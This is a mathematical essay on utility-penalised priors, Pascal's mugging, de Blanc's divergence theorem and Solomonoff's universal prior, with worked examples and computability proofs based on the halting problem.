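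The St. Petersburg game has this structure. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2^n units of utility if that takes n tosses. The probability of that prize is 2^-n, or one over its utility, so each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the trouble this causes when agents compare options. In Mark Colyvan's variant, the Petrograd game, the player wins one unit more than in the St. Petersburg game whatever the coin does. The Petrograd game is clearly better, but both games have the same infinite expected utility. Colyvan compares them by summing the probability-weighted differences between their prizes outcome by outcome, which gives 1. Martin Peterson pointed out that this method fails when some of the prizes are themselves St. Petersburg games, because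 the sum may then contain both +∞ and −∞.

With a finite list of N outcomes, the expected utility is finite and equals the harmonic mean of the utilities, N / Σ 1/u(n). For utilities of 1, 2 and 4, it is 12/7, with each outcome contributing 4/7. Adding an outcome worth 3↑↑↑↑3 raises this to about 16/7. The vast reward no longer dominates, but it still contributes as much as any other outcome, so a mugger who can describe a thousand different rewards of this kind gets a thousand such contributions. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* calls it "kind of strange" that every deal should have the same expected utility. The Forum post raises less objection to long shots with moderate odds. It describes a chance of about 1/N of deciding an election that affects N people as a perfectly good reason to vote. This is plausible for a single gamble, but it doesn't resolve the problem of an infinite list of them.

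### The weights 2^-n / u(n)

The factor 2^-n solves all three problems. Since u(n) is at least 1, each weight is at most 2^-n, and the normalising constant

Z = Σ_n 2^-n / u(n)

is at most 2. It is also at least 1/u(0), the weight of the first outcome, so we never divide by zero. The weights after the Nth add up to at most 2^-N. An algorithm that wants Z to within one part in a million can therefore stop at n = 20, however irregular u may be.

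Whether the normalising constant is computable depends on whether the sum of the weights converges at a computable rate, as in Calude's definition of a computable number. When u(n) = 2^|q_n|, the sum of 1/u(n) has no computable rate of convergence, so the normalising constant is uncomputable. With the same utility function, the sum of 2^-n / u(n) does converge at a computable rate, so those weights give a computable constant.

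Each probability P(n) = 2^-n / (Z · u(n)) is then computable as well, because it is the quotient of two computable numbers and Z is not zero. Expected utility is

Σ_n P(n) · u(n) = Σ_n 2^-n / Z = 2/Z,

which is finite and never more than 2u(0). De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply, because the hypotheses are only the outcomes on the list and not every total computable function that fits the data.

For example, if u(n) = n + 1 again, the sum of 2^-n / (n + 1) over all n ≥ 0 is twice the series for ln 2, so Z = 2 ln 2, or about 1.3863.

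| n | u(n) | Weight | P(n) | P(n) · u(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7213 | 0.7213 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1803 | 0.3607 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/12 | 0.0601 | 0.1803 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/32 | 0.0225 | 0.0902 |
| 4 | 5 | 1/80 | 0.0090 | 0.0451 |
| All n | | 1.3863 | 1 | 1.4427 |

An algorithm could estimate Z without using the logarithm by adding the first ten weights, which come to 1.3861. The remaining weights add up to at most 2^-9, or about 0.0020, so Z lies between 1.3861 and 1.3881, and P(0) lies between 0.7204 and 0.7215. Adding each further weight halves the bound on the error.

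Expected utility hardly changes if utility grows much faster. Let u(0) = 1 and, for n ≥ 1, let u(n) be a tower of n twos, so the utilities are 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on. Z is then about 1.3203 and expected utility is about 1.51, compared with 1.44 before.

The weighting that provides this stability also makes expected utility depend on the order of the list. The contribution of outcome n is 2^-n / Z, so its share of the total depends only on its place on the list. The first outcome always supplies half of the expected utility, the second a quarter and the fourth a sixteenth, whether the fourth is worth 4 units or 3↑↑↑↑3. If the outcomes worth 1 and 5 in the table swap places, the probability of the outcome worth 5 rises from 0.009 to 0.314, and expected utility rises from 1.44 to 3.14. The agent therefore needs a reason to choose one order over another, which the utility function doesn't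 provide.

### Utility has no fixed zero point

Both sets of weights need a definite value for "one over utility", but an agent's preferences don't determine its utilities that precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with an agent that prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as holiday destinations. Suppose the agent is also indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and both describe the same preferences. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, states the general rule that two utility functions U and V represent the same preferences between gambles exactly when V = αU + β for some positive α and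 some β.

With the first scale, the weight 1/u is undefined for Amsterdam. With the second scale, the weights are 1 for Amsterdam, 1/4 for Bangkok and 1/5 for Cardiff, which give probabilities of 20/29, 5/29 and 4/29.

The probabilities can also differ when no utility is zero. Utilities of 1, 2 and 4 have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which sum to 7/4, so the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If we add 1 to every utility, the weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5, which sum to 31/30, so the probabilities become 15/31, 10/31 and 6/31. This can change what the agent does. Suppose someone offers it a small bet at even odds, with stakes in utility, that the first outcome will occur. The agent should accept if it has the first prior, because 4/7 is more than a half, but refuse if it has the second, because 15/31 is less.

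Adding a larger constant, such as 1,000, to each utility makes the three outcomes almost equally probable, with probabilities of about 0.3338, 0.3334 and 0.3328. Subtracting almost 1 from each brings the probability of the first outcome close to one. The probabilities still depend on the constant when the factor 2^-n is included. Adding 1 to every utility in the table lowers P(0) from 0.721 to 0.647 and raises expected utility, converted back to the original scale, from 1.44 to 1.59.

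Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change these priors, because the number cancels when we normalise. Only the choice of zero point affects them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a text on decision theory, illustrates the difference with lengths and temperatures. An arm four times as long as a pencil in centimetres is also four times as long in inches. But Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros as well as different units, so 20 °C is twice 10 °C, while the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

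Ordinary expected utility calculations don't have this problem. Adding a constant to the utility of every outcome adds the same constant to the expected utility of every action, because the probabilities sum to one and don't change. With a prior based on 1/u, the probabilities change too. In an example from *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*, adding a constant seems to reverse a choice. Vanilla has a utility of 3 and chocolate 8, so a 50% chance of chocolate is better than certain vanilla, by 4 to 3. After adding 4 to both utilities, the gamble seems worse, because half of 12 is 6, which is less than 7. But this omits the chance of getting neither flavour, whose utility must also rise, from 0 to 4. The gamble is therefore worth 6 + 2 = 8, still one more than vanilla.

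According to the encyclopedia, Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms has exactly one probability function, but the scale and zero point of its utility function remain free. Replacing u with u + 1 leaves the agent's preferences and probabilities unchanged, but it changes the probabilities that the 1/u rule requires. The rule therefore depends on a choice of zero point that preferences don't determine, which is a problem whether or not beliefs should depend on desires.

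One response is to penalise differences in utility, since a constant added to all utilities cancels out. The Forum post does this in effect by reducing a scenario's probability according to how much an action would change. This penalty is undefined wherever the action changes nothing. Paul Bartha's relative utility, described in the encyclopedia's entry on the St. Petersburg paradox, is another quantity that doesn't depend on the scale. It compares an outcome x with a reference outcome y by dividing u(x) − u(z) by u(y) − u(z), where z is a base point no better than either. If the utilities of x, y and z are 10, 20 and 0, the result is 0.5, and it stays 0.5 if we add 5 to all three. But someone has to choose z, and dividing by relative utility requires a z strictly worse than every outcome on the list.

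Utility could also come from something other than preferences between gambles, such as the number of happy lives. It then has a natural zero (no happy lives) and a natural unit (one happy life). But one over utility is undefined for a world with no happy lives, because its utility is zero.

### Zero and negative utilities

A utility of zero leaves 1/u undefined, and a negative utility gives a negative weight. For example, utilities of −2, 1 and 4 have weights of −1/2, 1 and 1/4. These sum to 3/4, and dividing by the sum gives "probabilities" of −2/3, 4/3 and 1/3. Adding a constant can make all utilities positive only if the utilities have a lower bound. Even then, infinitely many constants work, and each gives a different prior.

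The usual fix is to divide each outcome's weight by max(1, |u(n)|). Outcomes with utilities between −1 and 1 then receive no penalty, and equally large positive and negative utilities receive the same penalty. Penalising only good outcomes would not be enough, because expected utility could still be −∞. This happens if u(n) = −4^n and the weights are 2^-n, since outcome n then contributes −2^n before normalisation.

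The repaired weights 2^-n / max(1, |u(n)|) are at most 2^-n, so the normalising constant and the prior are still computable by the earlier argument. A simpler repair is to divide by |u(n)| when it is non-zero and by 1 when it is zero. This also works when utilities are whole numbers, because every non-zero one is at least 1 in absolute value. It can fail with fractions. If u(n) = 4^-n, the weight 2^-n / |u(n)| is 2^n, so the weights have an infinite sum and cannot be normalised. If utilities are computable real numbers, there is also no algorithm that can always tell whether a utility is exactly zero or just very small, and the two cases would have very different weights. The function max(1, |u|) is never below 1 and does not jump at zero, so a good approximation to the utility always gives a good approximation to the weight.

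Expected utility is finite too, and doesn't depend on the order in which we add the outcomes' contributions, because the contribution of outcome n is at most 2^-n / Z in absolute value. Weaker penalties don't guarantee this. For example, if outcome n has utility (−2)^n and probability 2^-n for n ≥ 1, the contributions are −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on, and their sum doesn't converge in any order.

The Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, uses the same coin tosses as the St. Petersburg game, but the player wins 2^n / n units if n is odd and loses that amount if n is even. Each probability is therefore 1/(n · |u(n)|), a slightly stronger penalty than 1/|u(n)|. The contributions to expected utility are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, which sum to ln 2, or about 0.69, in this order. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows, taking two negative terms after each positive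 one gives half as much, and other orders can give any total. If the probabilities had a factor of 2^-n in place of 1/n, every order would give the same total.

The repair still leaves the zero point arbitrary. If three outcomes have utilities of −3, 0 and 3, and we omit the factor 2^-n for simplicity, the weights are 1/3, 1 and 1/3, and the probabilities are 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. Adding 3 to every utility changes the weights to 1, 1/3 and 1/6, and the probabilities to 2/3, 2/9 and 1/9. The most probable outcome is now the worst one instead of the middle one, although the agent's preferences are the same.

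The unit of utility no longer cancels, because dividing by max(1, |u|) penalizes only outcomes where |u| is greater than 1. Utilities of 1, 2 and 4 still give probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Divided by ten, they become 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which are all below 1, so each outcome has a probability of 1/3. The choice of formula also affects the probabilities. Dividing by 1 + |u(n)| would also keep the prior computable and expected utility finite, but in the example with utilities of −3, 0 and 3 it gives 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 instead of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5.

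## Dividing by utility when hypotheses are programs

In de Blanc's setting, the agent has a numbered list of programs rather than outcomes. The utility that goes with the nth entry is u(φ_n(k)), the utility of whatever program n returns for action k. The idea of dividing by utility arose in a discussion of his theorem, where participants disagreed about it partly because they meant different things by u(n).

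### The exchange of 2011

In the comments on Phil Goetz's LessWrong post *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, a commenter called Manfred asked why one couldn't number the possible outcomes and set p(n) to 2^-n / u(n), which seemed to him "too easy to have been missed". He suspected that the theorem held only for agents that don't get to choose their own probabilities. Goetz called the idea clever but replied that nobody knew that these probabilities summed to one, though they would if every utility were 1. Another commenter objected that p(n) must always return a value, but u(n) sometimes wouldn't have one because some computation doesn't halt. Goetz disagreed because the theorem stipulates a computable utility function. Someone then explained that Manfred's u(n) corresponds to u(φ_n(k)) in the paper. The next reply repeated that the utility function is computable for every input,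 and the one after it pointed out that φ_n(k) may not halt.

The last reply settles the matter. The function u, which takes an outcome and returns a number, is total, as Goetz said. But the weights require a different function, which takes n and returns u(φ_n(k)). To calculate it, we run program n on k and then apply u to the result. If the program never halts, there is no result to apply u to, so this second function is partial even though u is total. This is easy to miss because logicians also call a partial function "computable" if some program returns its value wherever it is defined.

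Suppose the list began with the six programs below. (In a real programming language they would come much later.) The agent is considering action 3, and outcome x has utility x + 1.

| n | What the program does with k | Outcome for k = 3 | Utility | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Returns k + 1 | 4 | 5 | 1/20 |
| 3 | Repeats one instruction forever | None | Undefined | Undefined |
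| 4 | Returns a tower of k twos | 16 | 17 | 1/272 |
| 5 | Tests 4, 6, 8, … and returns the first that is not the sum of two primes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 6 | Subtracts 2 from k until exactly 0 is left, then returns 0 | None | Undefined | Undefined |

Program 5 searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The reference article *Goldbach's conjecture* reports that the conjecture holds for all numbers below 4 × 10^18 but that nobody has proved it. If it is true, program 5 runs forever and has no weight. If it is false, the program returns a number of at least 4 × 10^18, and its weight is positive but less than 8 × 10^-21. A proof would fill in this row of the table, but no algorithm can fill in the whole column, because it would have to determine which programs halt.

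### Giving the other programs zero weight

The obvious repair is to exclude the programs that don't halt. For simplicity, let all utilities be whole numbers of at least 1, and define

w_k(n) = 2^-n / u(φ_n(k)) if φ_n(k) halts, and w_k(n) = 0 if it does not.

Every program either halts on k or doesn't, whether or not anyone can find out which, so this gives exactly one number for each n. No weight exceeds 2^-n, and the numbers 2^-n sum to one over n = 1, 2, 3, …, so the total

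Z_k = Σ_n w_k(n)

is at most 1. It is also positive, because some programs halt. Dividing by it gives probabilities P_k(n) = w_k(n) / Z_k that sum to one. As a mathematical object, then, the prior exists.

It also gives action k a finite expected utility. Programs with zero weight contribute nothing, and for the others the utility cancels:

EU(k) = Σ P_k(n) · u(φ_n(k)) = H_k / Z_k,

where H_k is the sum of 2^-n over the programs that halt on k. Since H_k is at most 1, EU(k) is at most 1/Z_k. In the table, program 1 alone contributes 1/2 to Z_3, so EU(3) can't be more than 2.

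We can narrow this down. Programs 1, 2 and 4 contribute 0.8125 to H_3 and about 0.5537 to Z_3, while programs 3 and 6 contribute nothing. Program 5 and all the programs after program 6 can together add at most 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.047, to either sum. If they all returned outcomes with a utility of 1, EU(3) would be 1.43, and if they all returned outcomes with enormous utilities, it would be close to 1.55. The true value lies between these two, even though we know nothing about infinitely many of the programs. Better estimates require knowing which of the later programs halt.

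The weights are lower semicomputable, because an algorithm can output 0 for w_k(n) until program n halts on k and then output the exact value. Dovetailing all programs approximates Z_k from below in the same way.

### Why no algorithm can compute the weights or their total

Each individual weight is a computable number. For example, w_3(5) is either 0 or one particular fraction, and a short program can print either value, although we don't know which program prints the correct one. But no single algorithm can calculate w_k(n) for every n.

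To prove this, choose any outcome a. For each program e, let r(e) be the number of a program that ignores its input, runs program e on input e, and returns a if that run ends. An algorithm can find r(e), because writing down the program doesn't require running it. The weight w_k(r(e)) is 2^-r(e) / u(a) if program e halts on input e, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that approximated the weight to within a third of 2^-r(e) / u(a) would distinguish these cases and so solve the halting problem.

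All these programs return the same outcome if they return anything, so differences in utility play no part in the proof.

The normalising constant Z_k is not computable either. Suppose an algorithm could approximate it to any requested accuracy. To find out whether program e halts on input e, we let ε = 2^-r(e) / u(a), dovetail all programs on input k, and add up the weights of those that halt. We stop when the running total is certain to exceed Z_k − ε. If program r(e) has not halted by then, it never will, because its weight of ε would take the total past Z_k. As before, this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

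Goetz's first objection therefore matters more here than it did with a list of outcomes. The weights 2^-n / u(n) didn't sum to one there either, but an algorithm could calculate their total and divide by it. Here the total exists, but no algorithm can calculate it, and dividing by it makes the probabilities harder to approximate than the weights were. If P_k were lower semicomputable, it would also be computable, because its values sum to exactly one. But P_k(r(e)) is either 0 or at least 2^-r(e) / u(a), since Z_k is at most 1, so an algorithm that computed P_k would decide whether program e halts.

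P_k is therefore only limit computable. Its estimates can go down as well as up, because each newly halted program increases the total we divide by. If we run the programs in the table, the estimate of P_3(1) is 1 when only program 1 has halted, 0.909 after program 2 halts and 0.903 after program 4 halts. The total cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, so once programs 1 and 2 have both halted, the agent knows that program 1 is exactly ten times as probable as program 2.

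### The case of constant utility

Suppose every outcome has a utility of 1, so the agent doesn't care what happens and dividing by utility changes nothing. Program n then has weight 2^-n if it halts on k and 0 if it doesn't, and Z_k equals H_k, the number whose nth binary digit is 1 if program n halts on k and 0 otherwise. H_k is a version of Calude and Chaitin's number H, with k as the programs' input.

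(Some numbers have two binary expansions, such as 0.1000… and 0.0111…, but one of them always ends in nothing but zeros and the other in nothing but ones. Infinitely many programs halt on k and infinitely many don't, so Z_k has only one.)

For the list in the table, Z_3 begins 0.1101, and its fifth digit is 0 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and 1 if it is false. Calculating this normalising constant to five digits would therefore settle the conjecture. Goetz's remark that the probabilities would sum to one if all utilities were 1 is also wrong for programs, because the excluded programs leave the total below one.

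With the zero-weight repair, the weights can't be computed because the programs that don't halt are excluded, not because of the division by utility. If a program that never halts instead keeps its full weight of 2^-n, as if having no outcome were worth 1, the division itself can make the weights uncomputable. When every outcome has a utility of 1, the weights are all 2^-n, which is easy to compute. But if some outcome b has a utility of 2, a program that runs e on input e and then returns b has a weight of 2^-n if the run never ends and half of that if it does, so computing its weight would decide whether e halts on input e. An algorithm can still approximate these weights from above, by starting at 2^-n and lowering the estimate if the program halts and returns b.

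### No computable lower bound

An agent might not need exact weights. De Blanc's theorem requires only a total computable function λ that gives a positive lower bound on the probability of each admissible hypothesis. If no utility exceeds M, then even under the zero-weight repair, every program that halts on k has a weight of at least 2^-n / M, so λ(n) = 2^-n / M works although the weights themselves are uncomputable.

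When u is computable and unbounded, no total computable function λ with rational values satisfies

0 < λ(n) ≤ w_k(n) for every n such that φ_n(k) halts.

Suppose that there were one. For each program e, let s(e) be the number of a program that works as follows:

- It runs program e on input e and counts the steps.
- If the run ends after t steps, it returns the first outcome y with u(y) ≥ t.

Such an outcome exists because u is unbounded, so program s(e) halts on k exactly when program e halts on input e. If it does halt, then

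λ(s(e)) ≤ w_k(s(e)) = 2^-s(e) / u(y) ≤ 1/t,

and therefore t ≤ 1/λ(s(e)).

This bounds the running time of e before we run it. To find out whether program e halts on input e, we calculate λ(s(e)), which is possible because λ is total. If the value is zero or negative, e never halts, since λ is positive for every program that does. If the value is positive, we run e for 1/λ(s(e)) steps, and if e hasn't halted by then, it never will. This procedure would solve the halting problem, so λ cannot exist.

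Any positive total computable function proposed as a lower bound, even one over a tower of n twos, must fail for infinitely many halting programs, because we could correct a finite number of failures by hand. One comment in the 2011 discussion said that Busy Beaver growth would make the sum diverge unless the utility function tended to zero uncomputably fast. The penalised prior keeps the utility function unchanged and instead makes the probabilities of some hypotheses shrink that fast.

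De Blanc's condition differs from the one in this proof in three small ways. First, it covers only total functions that agree with the data, so we make program s(e) return the recorded outcomes for the actions the agent has already tried. Then s(e) computes a total function that fits the data whenever e halts on input e. Second, the condition concerns the probability of a function, which includes the weight of every program that computes it. All of those programs return the same y for action k, so their weights add up to at most 1/u(y), which is at most 1/t. Third, the agent's probabilities are the weights divided by Z_k. If z is any positive fraction known to be less than Z_k, which we can find by running programs until one halts, the bound on the running time becomes 1/(z · λ(s(e))), and the same contradiction follows.

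The penalised prior therefore violates the computable lower bound condition, so it can have a finite expected utility without contradicting the theorem. Manfred was nearly right to suspect that the result depended on restricting the agent's choice of probabilities. The theorem covers any prior for which a total algorithm can find positive lower bounds, and no such algorithm exists for his prior.

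The self-referring program in the short proof of the theorem also does not work for this prior. The program needs a positive lower bound on its own weight before it can return an outcome. With the weights w_k, no such bound is available until the program has halted, so it never halts and its weight is zero.

However, a partial computable function satisfies every part of the condition except totality. Given n, it runs program n on k and, if the program halts, returns w_k(n). This value is the exact weight, not just a lower bound, and is positive wherever the condition requires. The function is undefined for programs that never halt on k.

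### Whether the condition is artificial

The first commenter on *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* to explain Goetz's error also thought the theorem was easy to oversell. He called the lower bound condition a "weird constraint" because the agent must calculate a number for the probability of φ_n if φ_n is a meaningful hypothesis, without knowing whether it is one. His example was the first hypothesis whose utility exceeds the result of a computation that may not halt, which is very close to the program s(e) in the proof.

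If λ needed a value only for programs that halt, the penalised prior would meet the condition, and the theorem would be false. So unbounded utility and open-mindedness alone do not make expected utility diverge.

The condition is still weaker than the complaint suggests, because λ may return any number for a program that doesn't halt. An agent that assigns computable probabilities based on a program's length or its place on the list automatically meets the condition. An agent violates it only by making a hypothesis's probability depend on the result of running the program, or by assigning probabilities in some other way that no algorithm can reproduce.

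Whether that is strange depends on what you already think of the penalty. Suppose a stranger promises to pay you the amount written in a sealed envelope. If you judge promises only by how complicated they are, you can say how credible this one is straight away. If you find large promises less credible than small ones, you can't set a positive lower bound on its credibility until you have opened the envelope, which isn't strange. (Some envelopes never open, just as program 5 never halts if Goldbach's conjecture is true.) An agent with a good reason to penalise utility therefore has a good reason to reject the condition. But calling the condition artificial isn't a reason to penalise utility, and without such a reason the 2^-n weights seem a more natural starting point.

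### The prior changes with the action

The subscript k in w_k does not appear in Manfred's formula. The utility of a hypothesis depends on what the agent does, so the formula gives a different prior for each action.

An agent facing a mugger might have two hypotheses, program 1, in which he is lying, and program 2, in which he is honest. Refusing to pay has a utility of 2 in either case. Paying has a utility of 1 if he is lying and 10^100 if he is honest. When the agent considers refusing, the weights are 1/4 and 1/8, so the probability that the mugger is honest is 1/3. When it considers paying, the weights are 1/2 and 1/(4 × 10^100), and the probability drops to 5 × 10^-101. The mugger's honesty doesn't depend on the agent's choice in this example, so the two probabilities can't both be the agent's belief about him.

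The choices that result are more coherent than the beliefs. The expected utility of refusing is 2 and that of paying is about 1.5, so the agent refuses. In general, EU(k) is H_k / Z_k. If the same programs halt for every action, H_k is the same for all of them, and the best action is the one with the smallest

Z_k = Σ 2^-n / u(φ_n(k)), over the programs that halt.

An ordinary agent with a fixed prior proportional to 2^-n over the same programs and the utility function −1/u would make exactly the same choices. That function always lies between −1 and 0, so the penalty is equivalent to the first of de Blanc's ways out, a bounded utility function, and has the same drawback. On this scale, an outcome with u = 100 is only 0.01 below the upper limit, so the agent would hardly care about the difference between it and any larger reward.

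The equivalence fails if some programs halt for one action and not for another, as program 6 does for even and odd k. Suppose that program 1 gives two actions a utility of 10 each, while program 2 gives the first action a utility of 1 and never halts on the second. The first action has an expected utility of (3/4) / (3/10) = 2.5. The second has an expected utility of 10, because program 2, the only hypothesis that might have lowered it, drops out of the calculation.

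### Using one prior for all actions

To have a single prior, the agent could choose a reference action k_0 and use the weights w_{k_0} throughout. But this makes expected utility finite only for k_0. Let k be any other action and a some fixed outcome. For each m, the recursion theorem gives a program with some number e that returns a for action k_0 and, for every other action, returns the first outcome with a utility of at least m · 2^e. Its weight is 2^-e / u(a), since the penalty takes account only of a. Before normalisation, it therefore adds at least

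(2^-e / u(a)) · m · 2^e = m / u(a)

to the expected utility of k. Since m can be as large as we like, the sum is infinite.

If there are only finitely many actions, the agent can divide each program's prior by the largest utility that the program yields for any action. Each program then contributes at most 2^-n to the expected utility of any action, before normalisation. However, adding an action can change what the agent believes about everything else. With infinitely many actions, a program may have no largest utility to divide by. For example, Program 2, which returns k + 1, yields a higher utility for each successive action. Treating one over infinity as zero would exclude this very simple hypothesis.

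A better repair divides by the largest utility over the first n actions only. Let

v_n = max { u(φ_n(1)), u(φ_n(2)), …, u(φ_n(n)) }

and give program n a weight of 2^-n / v_n if it halts on all of these actions, and 0 otherwise. These weights are lower semicomputable, because an algorithm can run the program on each of the n actions and raise its guess from 0 when the last run ends. For any action k, every program from the kth onwards has been penalised for its outcome under k, so it contributes at most 2^-n before normalisation. Only the k − 1 programs before it can contribute more. If each of them has an outcome for action k, their total contribution is finite, and so is EU(k). The same prior therefore works for every action.

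It still has no computable lower bound. Program s(e) returns the same outcome for every untried action, so it incurs the full penalty as long as at least one of the first s(e) actions is untried. We can ensure this by adding idle instructions to the program until its number, s(e), is high enough.

The condition that each earlier program has an outcome for action k can fail, because a program might halt on the first n actions and run forever on a later one. It then has a positive weight but no utility for that action, which leaves EU(k) undefined. Admitting only total programs would solve this, but it would make the weights so much harder to approximate that they would not even be limit computable. If they were, a device that could settle every halting question could determine when the guesses about whether a given weight is zero had stopped changing. It could then decide which programs are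 total, which no such device can do.

Expected utility under this prior can be enormous even where it is defined. Program 4 in the table returns a tower of k twos. Its largest utility over the first four actions is 65,537, so its weight is about 9.5 × 10^-7. For action 5 it returns 2^65,536, which adds more than 10^19,722 to that action's expected utility. Action 6 is far better, and no action is best. Any fixed prior that gives program 4 a positive probability has the same consequence, so the repair is not the cause. But the repair does make the probability of program 4 depend on how the agent numbers its actions. If actions 4 and 5 swapped places, the largest utility among the first four would be 2^65,536 + 1, and the weight of program 4 would fall from about 10^-6 to about 3 × 10^-19,730, although the hypothesis would be the same.

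## Universal priors that leave some probability unassigned

An algorithm can approximate the weights w_k from below but not the probabilities P_k, because dividing by the unknown total Z_k makes the estimates fall as well as rise. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 universal prior does not divide by such a total. It gives every program a weight in advance, whether or not the program will ever print anything. If a program stops printing, its weight goes to no further outcome, so the probabilities of the possible continuations sum to less than one.

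### The sequence prior M

Solomonoff wanted to predict the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far, so his programs don't have to halt. In the modern version of his theory they run on a monotone machine, which reads its program one bit at a time, prints its output one bit at a time and cannot erase what it has printed. From here on, let T be a universal machine of this kind. A string of bits p is a program for x if T has printed x, and possibly more, after reading p, but not after reading only part of p. The prior is

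M(x) = Σ 2^-|p|, over all programs p for x.

M(x) is the probability that T's output begins with x when coin tosses supply the program. Without the condition about reading only part of p, every extension of a program would also count, and the sum would be infinite. A program that prints zeros forever counts towards M for every string of zeros, but it contributes nothing to the universal distribution m, which covers only finished outputs.

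As with Ω, we can approximate M from below by dovetailing all programs and adding 2^-|p| to a running sum for x whenever we find a program p for x. The algorithm never detects that a program has gotten stuck before printing x, but this causes no error, because such a program should contribute 0 to M(x) and has added nothing to the sum.

Sterkenburg writes that Solomonoff's presentation was not fully rigorous and that Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, supplied the precise framework. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* credits a 1970 paper by Levin and Alexander Zvonkin with fixing a flaw in the original definition.

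A machine with only four programs shows where probability goes missing. Each program is two bits long and so has a weight of 1/4.

| Program | Output | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 000… | 0, 00, 000, … |
| B | 0, then nothing more | 0 |
| C | 111… | 1, 11, 111, … |
| D | Nothing | No string of one or more bits |

The first bit is 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4. The unassigned 1/4 is the weight of D. Another 1/4 is left unassigned at the second bit, because M(0) is 1/2 but M(00) is 1/4 and M(01) is 0.

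### Listing all semimeasures

For sequences, a semimeasure is a function ν that gives each finite string a number between 0 and 1 such that

ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1)

for every string x. It is a measure, an ordinary assignment of probabilities, if the two sides are always equal and the empty string has a probability of exactly one. M is not a measure. For every x, some programs print x and then nothing more, so, as *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* points out, M(x) is always strictly greater than M(x0) + M(x1).

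Allowing a shortfall makes it possible to list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures. To build the nth one, an algorithm runs the nth program in a list of all programs and reads its output as a series of claims of the form "the probability of x is at least q", where q is a fraction. The algorithm keeps a table in which every string starts with the value 0. For each claim, it raises the value of x to q if it is lower, then raises the values of x's prefixes where necessary so that each string still has at least the combined value of its two one-bit extensions. If these changes would push the empty string's value above 1, the algorithm rejects them and freezes the table.

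For example, if the program outputs a lower bound of 0.6 for the probability of 00, the values of 0 and the empty string also rise to 0.6. If it then outputs a lower bound of 0.5 for 1, the empty string would need a value of 1.1, which is more than 1, so the table omits the new bound and stops changing.

If the program outputs correct lower bounds that converge to some semimeasure ν, we never reject any of them. The values in the table can't exceed those of ν, because ν satisfies the same inequalities, and so they converge to ν. If the program outputs bounds that no semimeasure can satisfy, or stops producing output, the table stops changing but still contains a semimeasure. Applying this procedure to every program gives a list ν_1, ν_2, ν_3, … of all lower semicomputable semimeasures and nothing else.

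The procedure would not work for measures. When a program stops producing output, its table usually violates the equalities, and we can't tell whether the program will ever produce more. Sterkenburg compares the step from measures to semimeasures with the step from total to partial functions. In both cases, the larger class has a computable list because it includes the objects that fail the stricter definition.

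We can now combine the whole list into one prior,

ξ(x) = Σ_n 2^-n · ν_n(x).

An algorithm can approximate ξ from below by approximating each ν_n, and ξ is a semimeasure because each ν_n is one. Therefore ξ is itself on the list, unlike the diagonal function for a list of total programs. It also dominates every ν_n, since ξ(x) is at least 2^-n · ν_n(x).

According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved in 2011 that M is a mixture of this kind, with different weights. It therefore dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure too. Dominance limits how badly a prior can predict. Suppose we score a predictor by adding up the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to each bit that occurred. If ν_20 has a weight of 2^-20 in the mixture, the mixture's total exceeds ν_20's by at most 20 bits, however long the sequence is. Leike and Hutter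 state a related guarantee for data from a computable measure in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015). If a predictor that knows the measure makes E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a term of order √E.

### Filling in the missing probability

All the probability is assigned if we also count finite outputs as possible outcomes. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) mentions this reading, in which M is a probability measure on finite and infinite strings together. In the example, the output is exactly "0" with probability 1/4 and empty with probability 1/4. An agent would then need utilities for histories that stop. Sterkenburg finds this reading hard to reconcile with the claim that binary sequences can represent any prediction problem, because if they can, they can also represent the end of the data.

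Solomonoff proposed a normalisation that applies to one bit at a time. M_norm gives the empty string a probability of one, and for each string x and next bit a,

M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) · M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

In the example, the first bit is 0 with probability (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. After a 0, the next bit must also be 0, since only program A prints 0 and continues.

Normalisation keeps the ratio between the probabilities of the two possible next bits and never lowers any string's probability. To prove the second claim, suppose that M_norm(x) ≥ M(x), as is true for the empty string. M(x0) + M(x1) is at most M(x), so

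M_norm(xa) ≥ M(x) · M(xa) / M(x) = M(xa).

The inequality therefore holds for strings of every length, and M_norm dominates whatever M dominates.

Another way to obtain a measure is to keep only the programs that print infinitely many bits. Their contribution to x is

M_∞(x) = lim Σ M(xy), as n increases, where the sum is over all strings y of n bits.

A program that stops after outputting k bits contributes nothing to the sum once xy is longer than k bits. In the example, only A and C remain, so M_∞(0) and M_∞(1) are both 1/4. Dividing each by their total gives each bit a probability of 1/2.

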